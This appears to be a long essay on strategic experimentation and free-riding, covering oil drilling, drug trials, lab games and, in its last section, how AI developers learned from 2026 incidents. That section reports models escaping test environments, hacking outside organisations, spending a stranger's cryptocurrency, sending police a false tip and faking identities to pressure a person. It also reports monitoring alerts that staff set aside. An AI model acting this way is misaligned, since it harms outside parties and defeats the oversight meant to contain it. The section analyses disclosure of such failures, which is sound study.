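Instead, the operator always recommends the untested option if it knows the option is good, never if it knows the option is bad, and 22% of the time if it knows nothing. Out of 100 cases, the first user gets a recommendation in 24. In 4 of these, the operator knows the option is good. In the other 20 it knows nothing, and the option is good in 8. The option is thus good in 12 of the 24 cases, which is just enough for the user to follow the recommendation.

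The operator's chance of knowing the truth rises to 30% after the first user and 90% after the second, because each user can follow a recommendation. After the third, it knows for certain. The more likely it is to know already, the more often it can recommend the option when it does not know.

Early users get less useful advice under this scheme. The first user expects 50, but would expect 52 if the operator published its test. The fourth expects 70, so anyone who could choose when to arrive would wait, and free-riding would return. The scheme also fails if users compare results, or if the operator has no information at the start and everyone knows it. The operator must know what users believe and resist the temptation to recommend the untested option more often than it has promised.

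### Paying for trials

A subsidy directly rewards an agent for the information its trials give others. In the exponential model, an agent uses the risky arm if its own benefit from one more unit of effort, b, is at least the income it gives up, c = s − gp. A payment of σ per unit of effort relaxes this condition to b + σ ≥ c.

Suppose a planner would have all N agents experiment, and let V be what each agent's position is then worth as a steady yearly income. Each agent gets b from the effort of all N agents and bears the cost of its own, so V = s + Nb − c. Solving for b and setting σ = c − b gives the smallest payment that makes an agent willing to follow the plan:

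σ = [(N − 1)c − (V − s)] / N.

To keep the payments from changing V, the operator charges every agent the same amount, whether or not it experiments.

In the running example with two agents at a belief of 0.3, V is 50.58. A year of effort costs an agent 20 and is worth 10.3 to that agent, so a payment of 9.7 a year covers the difference. The effort would be worth 15 if this were the last trial, but it is worth less because more trials will follow under the planner's policy and might succeed anyway.

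| Belief | Income given up | Payment with two agents | Payment with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.30 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| 0.25 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| 0.083 | 41.7 | 0 | 37.5 |

The payment has to rise as the agents grow more pessimistic, because the risky arm's expected payoff falls and they give up more by trying it. The payment stops at the first success or when the agents' belief falls to the planner's cut-off, which is 1/4 for two agents and 1/12 for ten.

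A constant payment would correct only part of the problem. If an outside funder paid each of two agents 12.5 a year for full effort until the first success, they would stop experimenting at a belief of 1/4 instead of 1/3, as a planner would want. But in the symmetric equilibrium they would still divide their resource between the arms at low beliefs, experimenting less and less as their belief fell toward 1/4.

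A funder that wanted full effort throughout the decline in belief would have to pay about 17 a year at a belief of 0.3, rather than 9.7. If it pays without charging the agents, each unsuccessful trial brings the end of the payments closer, so the agents have a reason to work slowly.

The operator must therefore observe each agent's effort and know the payoffs, the success rate and the current belief. If it overestimates how promising the risky arm is, it pays too little and the agents reduce their effort. A contract like Wu's requires less information because it pays only after a breakthrough and doesn't have to be adjusted as the belief changes.

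Raising the money may also be costly. Hörner and colleagues discuss a model of research subsidies by Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018), in which a funding agency can overcome free-riding if public money costs society no more than its face value. If raising the money causes further losses, the best subsidy still leaves firms researching at less than full effort at some beliefs. The formula above includes only the agents' own payoffs. If their trials harmed outsiders, the right payment would be smaller and could become a tax.

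## Evidence from drug development and oil exploration

An oil company that drills a dry hole bears the cost alone, but the owners of nearby tracts learn that theirs may be dry too. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) describes exploratory drilling as a finite version of the game that Bolton and Harris studied. Each leaseholder can use the risky arm only once, by drilling, and only before the lease expires. Because the location, date and result of every well are recorded, economists have tested the theory more thoroughly in the oil industry than in most other industries.

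### Waiting for the neighbours in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter studied 2,255 leases for unexplored tracts off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, which the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. Neighbouring tracts often had similar geology but belonged to different firms. A firm that did not start drilling within five years lost its lease. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the tracts that firms explored produced oil or gas.

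Suppose two firms own neighbouring tracts. Both expect to profit from drilling now, but each would rather see the other's result first. Hendricks and Porter model this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting but each gains if the other gives in. In their figures, drilling is worth $3.65 million on average. At a discount rate of 1% a quarter, a firm that waits three months loses about $36,500. If its neighbour drills in that time, there is a 1 in 2 chance of a dry hole, which could save the firm the cost of its own well. That chance is worth $750,000. The firm is therefore indifferent between drilling and waiting if its neighbour drills with a probability of about 5% each quarter.

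If both firms drill at that rate, the chance that neither has drilled before the last quarter is 15%. A single owner of both tracts would drill one immediately, then decide three months later whether to drill the other. Firms wait longer to drill less promising tracts. If drilling were worth only $1 million and the possible saving stayed the same, the chance that neither firm drilled before the last quarter would rise to about 60%.

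Firms did rush to drill at the end of their leases, as this model predicts. The table gives the share of tracts still undrilled that firms began to drill in each year of the lease. It groups tracts by how many the government sold in the same area and year.

| Tracts sold together | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
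| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

In the quarterly data, the drilling rate peaks in the twentieth quarter, the last of the lease. The tracts that firms drilled in the final year were also of lower quality than those they drilled earlier.

Firms never drilled 24.3% of the tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million for those leases. The two-firm model predicts 25%, because the first well is dry half the time and the second firm then gives up. The match is closer than one would expect from such a simple model, since most areas had more than two tracts and some owners had probably lost interest for other reasons.

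Hendricks and Porter conclude that the firms did not coordinate. A well takes only about three months, so cooperating firms would have finished early in areas with few tracts. In about 65% of the areas with ten or fewer tracts, drilling did end before the fifth year, but these areas had only three tracts on average. Small groups of neighbouring firms may therefore have coordinated, although larger groups did not.

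The rush to drill before the deadline is weaker evidence of free-riding than it first appears, because owners might have put off doubtful tracts until the last moment regardless of who their neighbours were. This would produce much the same pattern in small and large areas. Hendricks and Porter can largely rule out one reason for such delay, the hope of higher prices, because real oil and gas prices hardly changed for most of the period. But a shortage of rigs or money could have delayed drilling. A more direct test is whether drilling starts sooner where one firm holds most of the leases, since that firm has less to gain by waiting for others. Hendricks and Porter found more first-year drilling in such areas, but the difference was not statistically significant.

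Hendricks and Porter's evidence on what firms learned from their neighbours is also mixed. In the first year, the price a firm had paid for a lease predicted well whether it would drill. By the last year it no longer did, as one would expect if firms had come to rely on newer information. However, the number of wells drilled nearby had a stronger effect on later drilling than the number that found oil or gas. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms may have seen the drilling itself sooner than its results.

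Lin (2011), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, points out that neighbouring firms may face extraction externalities as well as information externalities. If two tracts lie over the same pool, the oil that one firm extracts is no longer available to the other, so both have a reason to drill quickly. Drilling dates show only the combined effect of this incentive and the incentive to wait for information.

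Firms could have avoided both problems by agreeing on a joint drilling plan. They often agreed to share the revenue from a common pool, but such agreements covered only 383 of the 2,255 tracts and did not extend to the wider area that a well gave information about. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms read the seismic surveys differently and so could not agree on their shares. A firm that explained its reading would also have helped its rivals in the next auction.

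*Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) presents a theoretical model in which firms drill too little in areas they think unpromising and too much in areas they think likely to contain a large pool of oil. Bargaining over clearly defined rights to information can correct the underdrilling but not the overdrilling, because firms have an incentive to hide what they already know.

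### How much North Sea firms lost by waiting

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, uses better data on neighbours. It covers the northern British North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to oil companies, which had to drill little to keep their licences. A company could keep a well's results confidential for about five years.

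Drilling a well gave companies information about nearby blocks as well as its own. Hodgson estimates that the chances of success on two neighbouring blocks were correlated at 0.47, and that a result stopped being useful about three blocks away. Companies were more likely to drill a block when they held more of the blocks around it, and they drilled less after the government issued more nearby licences to other companies. Both findings are what one would expect if companies were waiting for one another to drill. A deadline alone can explain the rush in the Gulf, but it cannot explain these findings.

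Results also leaked before the five years were up, for example through shared contractors. Nobody recorded these leaks, so Hodgson infers them from how companies behaved. Suppose a company is 2.5 percentage points more likely to drill again after a success of its own than after a failure. If a rival's results make a difference of only 1.6 points, the company behaves as if it had seen 1.6/2.5, or 64%, of them. Hodgson's actual estimate is also 64%. To get it, Hodgson assumes that companies treat a rival's result exactly like their own once they have seen it.

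Hodgson used this estimate to simulate how exploration would have gone under other conditions. The last column gives the discounted value of oil revenue minus costs, in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Wells per developed block | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions | 1,554 | 33.7 | 47 | 5.35 |
| Companies expect to learn nothing from rivals | 1,675 | 56.2 | 31 | 9.27 |
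| All results shared, same drilling rules | 1,574 | 39.3 | 42 | 6.96 |
| No results shared, same drilling rules | 1,540 | 26.5 | 64 | 3.23 |
| Companies maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89.4 | 25 | 13.02 |

The second row measures free-riding. Companies in this simulation believe that no rival will ever drill again or reveal a result, so they have no reason to wait for one. They explore about a year and a half earlier. The number of wells rises by only 8%, but the number of developed blocks rises by two thirds. The value rises by 73%, or by 52% if future income is not discounted, which is the figure Hodgson emphasises. No policy could achieve this result, because it depends on companies falsely believing that they will learn nothing more from their rivals, who in fact keep drilling and revealing results.

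The third and fourth rows measure duplication. If companies follow the same drilling rules but see every result at once, they need fewer wells for each block they develop. If they see only their own results, they need many more, because they explore areas that others already know to be poor. Oil companies' duplicated exploration resembles the repeated dead ends in Akcigit and Liu's model, although the waste here is estimated by simulation rather than by directly counting repeated failures.

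A disclosure rule affects both what companies know and how long they wait to drill. Hodgson finds that the five-year confidentiality period was worse than a shorter or longer one. Immediate publication would have raised the value by 28%, to 6.85 billion. Companies would have drilled 2.5% fewer wells, but each well would have led to more development. A period of seven and a half years would also have been better, because companies would have gained less by waiting.

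The case for immediate publication is less secure than the 28% figure suggests. In another simulation, companies share all results and adjust their drilling accordingly, and the value is 4.72 billion, less than under the actual rules. Immediate publication should be equivalent to full sharing, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The 28% figure implies that openness would have helped, while the other simulation implies that the extra waiting would have outweighed the benefit.

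Hodgson also simulated grouping each company's licences together without changing how many it had. This increased a company's average number of neighbouring blocks from 1.64 to 2.01, so companies could learn more from their own wells and had less reason to wait for others. The number of developed blocks rose by 14% and the value by 4%. The reasoning is convincing, but the 4% estimate is unconvincing because it is smaller than the simulations' margin of error. The paper also prints identical results for a different simulation, in which companies expect oil prices to stay constant, so one set may be a mistake.

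### What fracking companies did with their rivals' data

North Dakota publishes detailed data on each well six months after a company has fracked it, so companies there did not have to wait for leaks. Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure to release the oil. Covert (2015), in *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms*, used these data to study all 4,408 wells that 82 companies fracked in the state's Bakken Shale from 2005 to 2012. The companies knew that the rock held oil, but they had to learn how much sand and water to use, and the best mix varied from place to place.

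By 2012, the company fracking an average well had experience with 171 of its own wells and could look up 2,786 fracked by others. Covert estimated how a well's output depended on its location and on the sand and water used, and compared each company's mix with the most profitable one. Companies captured about 20% of the possible profit in the early years and about 60% in 2012. The average well still earned about $8 million, when the best mix would have earned $16 million.

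Some of this shortfall was unavoidable because nobody knew the best mix in advance. Covert therefore repeated the comparison using only the data available when each company made its choice. By this measure, companies captured 80% of the profit they could have expected in 2005 and 60% in 2012. They were slow to adopt the different mix that the published data supported.

Covert found that companies preferred mixes with more predictable results, and would accept between $0.34 and $0.63 less in expected profit to reduce the standard deviation of profit by $1. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they were giving up profit to experiment. Most companies also gave their rivals' wells less weight than their own.

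The companies' lack of experimentation is consistent with free-riding, but their neglect of rivals' data is not, because a free-rider would have used what others had found. A dislike of risk, or distrust of outside data, explains both habits more simply. Covert treats each company as making its decisions alone, so his study cannot measure how much more the companies would have experimented without rivals. His measure of wasted profit also depends on how well he estimated the best mix, and engineers may have had good reasons for choices that look poor in the data.

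Steck (2018) studied when companies in the same industry chose to drill. He estimates that learning how to frack raised a well's expected profitability by 40%, and argues that companies that expect to learn from others may delay drilling when uncertainty is high. This is compatible with Covert's findings, because a company could delay a well in the hope of better information and still use that information poorly when it arrived.

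Covert's result casts doubt on Hodgson's estimate of leaks. If North Sea companies also gave less weight to rivals' results, some of the weak response that Hodgson attributes to secrecy came from distrust. Companies may then have seen more than 64% of the results, and publishing the rest sooner would have changed their behaviour less than he predicts.

### When a rival's drug fails

When a rival's drug fails, a firm has reason to doubt the science behind its own drug only if the two drugs work in a similar way, and it loses a competitor only if they treat the same disease.

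Suppose a mechanism, such as blocking a particular protein, has a 1/2 chance of working against a disease. If it works, any drug that uses it succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise the drug fails. A successful drug is worth 100 if it has the market to itself and 50 if it shares it. The table shows what a company's own drug is worth before and after a rival's drug fails, excluding the cost of finishing development.

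| Rival's drug | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | 21 | 17 |
| Same disease, unrelated mechanism | 25.5 | 30 |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 30 | 17 |

In the first row, the failure lowers the chance that the mechanism works from 50% to 29%, which outweighs the benefit of having no competitor. If finishing the drug costs 19, the company now gives up. In the second row, the failure removes a competitor but gives no information about the company's own drug. The third row assumes that a mechanism that fails against one disease also fails against the other, so the failure lowers the company's chance of success without removing a competitor.

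Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how drug companies respond when a competitor's drug fails. He compared the change in the rate at which companies dropped projects after such news with the change for projects that had received no such news. The response was strongest when the failed drug was aimed at the same market and used the same technology, with companies more than doubling their rate of dropping projects. Krieger concludes that learning about the science outweighs the effect of weaker competition.

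If only the first successful drug earned anything, then with the numbers above, the company's drug would be worth 12 before the rival's failure and 17 after it. The failure would therefore encourage the company to continue, as in Klein and colleagues' race. Companies instead drop closely related projects, which suggests that a second drug can still be profitable.

The comparison assumes that the two groups of projects would otherwise have developed alike. A discovery that discredited a mechanism could make several companies abandon it at about the same time, even if none of them had learned from another's trial. The response also doesn't show whether the companies were right to stop, because a company that drops a drug rarely finds out whether it would have worked.

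Hodgson suggests that his method could inform rules on publishing trial results, with the chemical similarity of two drugs replacing the distance between two wells. But his North Sea estimates would not carry over directly. Oil companies sell at a world price, so one company's discovery hardly affects what another can charge. Drug companies, however, compete for the same patients, and early disclosure could lead them to rush as well as to wait, as Bobtcheff and colleagues warn.

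### Delay, abandonment and duplication

The prediction that agents delay to learn from others has the broadest support. The late drilling in the Gulf fits it. The North Sea companies responded to who held the surrounding blocks, which is stronger evidence because it links the delay to neighbours. The estimate of a year and a half is less certain because it depends on Hodgson's whole model.

Krieger's result supports the exponential model's prediction that one agent's failure leads others to give up. The unexplored Gulf tracts also support it, but less clearly. The model also predicts that agents give up sooner than is best for them as a group, and only Hodgson's simulations address this prediction. They imply that companies maximising their joint profit would have drilled about two fifths more exploration wells by 1990.

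The evidence for duplication is the least direct. Hodgson infers it from how many more wells companies would have needed without shared results, and the companies Covert studied failed to learn from results that were already public. Publishing a failure prevents others from repeating it only if they give it as much weight as a failure of their own.

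## Evidence from laboratory games

Nobody can observe what an oil company believed about a tract when it put off drilling. In a laboratory game, however, the experimenter sets the payoffs and the starting belief and records every choice and result. The experimenter can then calculate what a rational player would believe at each moment and compare that player's choices with what people do. Most bandit experiments have studied people playing alone, and only a few have let players learn from one another.

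### Pairs and threes in the exponential model

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 people from a Sydney university's subject pool play the exponential model for money, in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average. The random ending took the place of discounting, because it made later payoffs less likely to arrive.

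Each player saw the choices and payoffs of the others in the group. In the linked groups, every member had the same type of risky arm, so one player's success was good news for all. In the control groups, the types were independent, so the others' results were uninformative and each member faced the same problem as an agent playing alone. Every group played the same six games, with the same random draws.

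With these payoffs, a lone agent should stop at a belief of 0.233. A planner would continue to 0.164 with two players and 0.127 with three. (Hoelzemann and Klein print 0.103 and 0.054, but the formula of Keller and colleagues gives the higher figures, and so do the payoffs that Hoelzemann and Klein calculate for the planner.)

Players could not divide their time between the arms at any one moment, so in every two-player Markov perfect equilibrium, exactly one player experiments when the belief is between 0.233 and 0.343. If players can use threats, both can keep experimenting until the belief falls to 0.233, as two lone agents would. The table shows the share of time players in two-person groups spent on the risky arm before a success. The predictions for linked pairs are for Markov equilibria with a finite number of swaps.

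| Belief that the arm is good | Control pairs, predicted | Control pairs, observed | Linked pairs, predicted | Linked pairs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.358 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 68% |
| 0.233 to 0.343 | 100% | 78% | 50% | 51% |
| Below 0.233 | 0% | 66–70% | 0% | 51% |

The middle row is the main evidence of free-riding. Linked players used the risky arm much less than control players at beliefs where a lone agent would still experiment. The result was almost the same in groups of three, at 51% for linked players and 78% for control players.

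The close match with the Markov prediction in that row is partly luck, because linked pairs also used the risky arm about half the time below 0.233. They also held back above 0.358, where in theory they had no reason to. The gap between control and linked pairs is 22 percentage points at high beliefs (the top row) and 27 in the middle range. In groups of three, the gaps are 30 and 27 points. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to free-ride in the middle range but misjudged where it began. Alternatively, people with a partner to watch may use the risky arm less from the start. Use of the risky arm fell more from high beliefs to the middle range in linked pairs than in control pairs, which counts against this second explanation, but groups of three showed no such difference.

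Over whole games, linked pairs used the risky arm 59% of the time, and the theory predicts 60% or 61% for the draws that occurred. The averages are close because pairs experimented too little at high beliefs and too much at low ones, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

The bottom row exaggerates how reluctant people are to stop. A control player who gives up at a belief of 0.3 learns nothing more, so their belief never reaches 0.233. The row therefore includes only persistent players, and only two of the six games lasted long enough to include any. Hudja also tested the one-player exponential model in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* and found that subjects commonly gave up earlier than predicted. His estimates point to risk aversion, slow belief updating and distorted probabilities as possible reasons.

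### Pioneers in the laboratory

Linked players swapped roles, as the Markov equilibria require. Before the first success, exactly one member of a linked pair was using the risky arm 63% of the time, compared with 20% in control pairs. Linked players changed arms about three times a game, while control players changed less than once.

In control pairs, 83% of players followed a simple cut-off rule. Only 29% of linked players did so, and most of those cases came from two games in which an early end or an early success left players little time to switch back.

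Linked pairs also stopped experimenting sooner. They first switched to the safe arm after about 18 seconds on average, when the belief would have been about 0.41 if both players had experimented until then. Control pairs first switched after 77 seconds, at a belief of about 0.32. At 0.41 the risky arm still paid more on average than the safe one, so even a player who cared only about the immediate payoff had no reason to switch.

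Players evidently understood when their partners' results were useful. Eye tracking showed that 39% of fixations in linked pairs were on the partner's payoffs, compared with 14% in control pairs. Linked pairs also earned 20% more, though this difference was only marginally significant, and linked groups of three earned 45% more.

Players did not settle on the best available equilibrium, in which both experiment until 0.233, even though it is simpler than taking turns. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling and conjecture that people are drawn to the idea of taking turns. The frequent swaps fit this explanation, but they do not show that players followed any particular equilibrium, because two people who switch back and forth independently would also produce long periods with a single pioneer.

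### Who goes first when the safe payoffs differ

Players with identical payoffs have to work out who should experiment. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, avoided this problem by giving the two players different safe payoffs. Their 52 subjects each played twenty rounds of two periods. In each period, a player chose between a safe payment, set at $4, $8 or $12, and three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls. Each red ball drawn paid $5. Both players saw the first-period draws before choosing again.

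Only the player with $8 had to think about the partner. If every share of red balls is equally likely, the three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so this player gives up 50 cents by going first. The information from the draws is worth $1.25 in the second period. The player with $8 should therefore go first when the partner has $12, because that partner should always play safe. A partner with $4 should always draw, and a second set of draws then adds information worth only 14 cents, so the player with $8 should wait.

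| Player's safe payment | Partner's safe payment | Share predicted to draw first | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | 100% | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | 0% | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | 100% | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | 0% | 2% |

Players with $8 usually let the partner with $4 take the risk. They drew more than twice as often when nobody else was likely to, which is evidence of strategic waiting. But even then they drew less than half the time, and the most common pattern among individual players was never to draw.

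Boyce and colleagues also report that when only one member of a pair drew, it was the predicted member at least 96% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the players with $4 and $12 each had one best choice regardless of what their partner did.

In 2009, Boyce, Bruner and McKee explained the reluctance to go first as undervaluation of information. Their published article, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), instead attributes it to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, and finds little role for attitudes to risk. Slight pessimism would be enough, since a player who expected 45 red balls in 100 rather than 50, with about the same uncertainty, would expect to lose 32 cents by going first instead of gaining 75. Hoelzemann and Klein criticize the design on related grounds. The subjects never learned how likely each mix of balls was, so their choices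 may reflect their own guesses or a dislike of unknown odds.

Players also tended to repeat their earlier choices. Given the same evidence, those who had drawn in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second. *Strategies in the Multi-Armed Bandit* reports a similar habit in people playing alone. Rules biased towards the arm they had just used best fit most of their choices. Even without free-riding, this inertia could slow both the spread of a good option and the abandonment of a bad one.

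### Groups that experiment more than predicted

Some of the errors in these games may occur because beliefs are difficult to calculate. O Sub Kwon therefore designed a variant of the exponential model in which the calculation is trivial, according to an abstract for the University of Melbourne's *Experimental Economics Seminar*. As in the original model, the theory predicts that a group will produce no more information than a single player. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, reports that Kwon's groups produced more because they kept experimenting at lower beliefs than predicted.

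This seems to conflict with Hoelzemann and Klein, who found that, below 0.233, each linked player experimented less than a control player, and concluded that there was no encouragement effect. But two linked players who each use the risky arm 51% of the time experiment more in total than one control player who uses it 66–70% of the time. So in both experiments, people in groups kept producing information after the point where the theory predicts they would stop.

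Brütt's own experiment adds a shared prize, which both team members receive if either makes a breakthrough. In each of two stages, they choose how much effort to put into a project of unknown quality. Some pairs work on one joint project and others on two separate ones, and effort is either visible or hidden.

In Bonatti and Hörner's theory, visible effort that fails discourages the partner on a joint project, so each member has a reason to do less at first. With separate projects, a member learns nothing about its own project from the other's failure, and the prediction is reversed. A member who has visibly worked hard and failed will probably do less later, so it is less likely that both succeed and one success is wasted. This encourages the partner, which gives each member a reason to do more at first.

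Visible effort in fact raised experimentation in both cases, and teams experimented more on joint projects than on separate ones. Brütt finds that members became more pessimistic after a partner's effort failed and expected their partners to react the same way, but they did not reduce their early effort to prevent this. She concludes that they were leading by example and setting a norm of hard work.

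The shared prize may explain why these teams did better than Hoelzemann and Klein's groups. A team member's effort could directly earn money for the partner, so players may have carried over habits of cooperation from ordinary teamwork. In the exponential model, a player helps the others only by giving them information, which is a less obvious favour.

### Following others against one's own clue

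Experimenters have tested herding more often than strategic bandits. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held one light ball and two dark ones. Players took turns privately drawing a ball from the same unknown urn and guessing aloud which of the two it was, and they earned money for a correct guess.

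Each draw points to the right urn with probability 2/3. If the first two players guess the same urn and both have followed their own draws, the odds in favour of that urn are 4 to 1. A third player whose draw points to the other urn should still put the odds at 2 to 1 and make the same guess as the first two. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses had made it rational to ignore one's own draw.

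People follow others less readily than this suggests. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 such experiments. When going against their own clue would have earned them more, players did so less than half the time. The average player followed the others only if the odds that the clue was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. The third player in Anderson and Holt's game faces odds of exactly 2 to 1.

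Weizsäcker based the odds on how play had actually turned out, including earlier players' mistakes, so distrust of their judgement does not justify the error. Overweighting one's own clue costs a player money, but it benefits later players because the player's choices reveal more to them. The fracking companies Covert studied showed a similar bias towards their own wells, although they could see their rivals' results as well as their choices.

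### Small stakes, short games and single players

List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, argues that the recent enthusiasm for field experiments is not a reason to abandon laboratory experiments. Field experiments on strategic experimentation are seldom possible anyway, since nobody can randomly assign good and bad oil fields to companies. But several features of the real cases are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

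Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects earned about 24 Australian dollars on average. The expected difference between a planner's solution and the worst Markov equilibrium was only 27 cents for each member of a pair, and 60 cents in a group of three, so players had little reason to work out the details of the theory. The risky option also could not do worse than pay nothing, whereas a drug company can lose years of spending and an aircraft maker can have its fleet grounded. People might wait longer for others to go first if a failed trial could ruin them.

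Ending a laboratory game at random after two minutes can represent impatience, but it can't reproduce a decade of research in which managers leave, money runs out and rivals change their plans. Companies that have dealt with each other for years may also have learned to cooperate or retaliate, which strangers have little chance to do in two minutes.

Companies differ from single players in other ways too. They can hire statisticians to avoid errors in updating, although Covert's companies showed that expertise does not guarantee better learning. The manager who approves a trial may also be punished if it fails and get no credit for what the company learned from it, which could make the company more cautious than any of the games predict.

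## What AI developers learn from one another's deployments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that some of its AI models had left a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two days later its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, began searching its own test records. Within a day it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations.

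For AI developers, the risky arm is running a new model before anyone knows how it will behave. They do this in products, training and tests, and most of the known failures of 2026 occurred in training and tests. As in the breakdown model, the companies learn from failures, and one company's failure is evidence about how the others' models might behave.

### How one disclosure led to another

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had reached the internet from an environment where this was not allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue, according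 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise that agents had been passing messages to one another.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

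Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company's review. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day because the review had turned up suspicious records. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other developers to search their records too.

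The later cases are less clear. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Irregular, which runs security tests for several AI developers, had run this test and the ones in which Claude failed. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta may have learned of it from Anthropic's announcement or directly from Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

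In the models of strategic experimentation, an agent always knows its own results. *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports, however, that Anthropic did not notice the three break-ins until it carried out the review. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore useful in a way the models leave out, because it showed Anthropic what to look for in evidence it already had.

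If OpenAI had announced the first escape in late May, Anthropic might have begun its search up to eight weeks sooner. But an agent reaching the internet is less alarming than an attack on another company, so the earlier news might not have led to the same search.

### Months between a failure and the news

The fourth Claude incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Muncaster (2026) reported it on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. OpenAI has also kept finding old cases. By mid-October its public list contained 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The table shows how some of the 2026 failures became public.

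| Failure | When it happened | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face detected it |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's news |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | September | Anthropic gathered records for METR |
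| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | A newspaper asked Google |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| An OpenAI model spends from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | October | OpenAI found it in September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic published a report |

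Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion. OpenAI may not have known about it for part of the 98 days. Of the four cases the company published in one week of October, it had found three only in August or September. Late detection and late disclosure have the same effect on other developers, but they need different remedies, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a failure does nothing about failures it hasn't discovered.

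These delays make a lack of news less informative. Suppose the probability q that a type of model is dangerous starts at 0.5, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of causing a serious failure within six months. If every failure becomes public at once, q falls to 0.33 after six months without news of one. If only one failure in four becomes public in that time, q falls only to 0.47. Several failures had already happened before July 2026 but had not yet become public, so the quiet until then was weak evidence of safety.

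### Who reports to whom

Developers learn about most of one another's models from documents that each company chooses to publish. A system card, which a company issues with a new model, describes the model's abilities and its behaviour in tests. System cards gave only a partial warning of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic writes in its later assessment that earlier cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but that its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the behaviour could be.

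Since 16 September, OpenAI has also had a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models act against its intentions. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six such reports from the previous six months. The scheme lets other developers see failures that harmed nobody outside OpenAI and might never have become public otherwise, but OpenAI itself decides which cases meet its criteria.

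Outsiders find some failures before the developer does. Transluce, a research group, reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack Canadian and American government websites. It said the agents in the American attempt appeared to come from OpenAI, but it could not confidently link the Canadian ones to the company. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software. Anthropic published its review of that case on 23 October. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October in which agents probed the group's website and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs.

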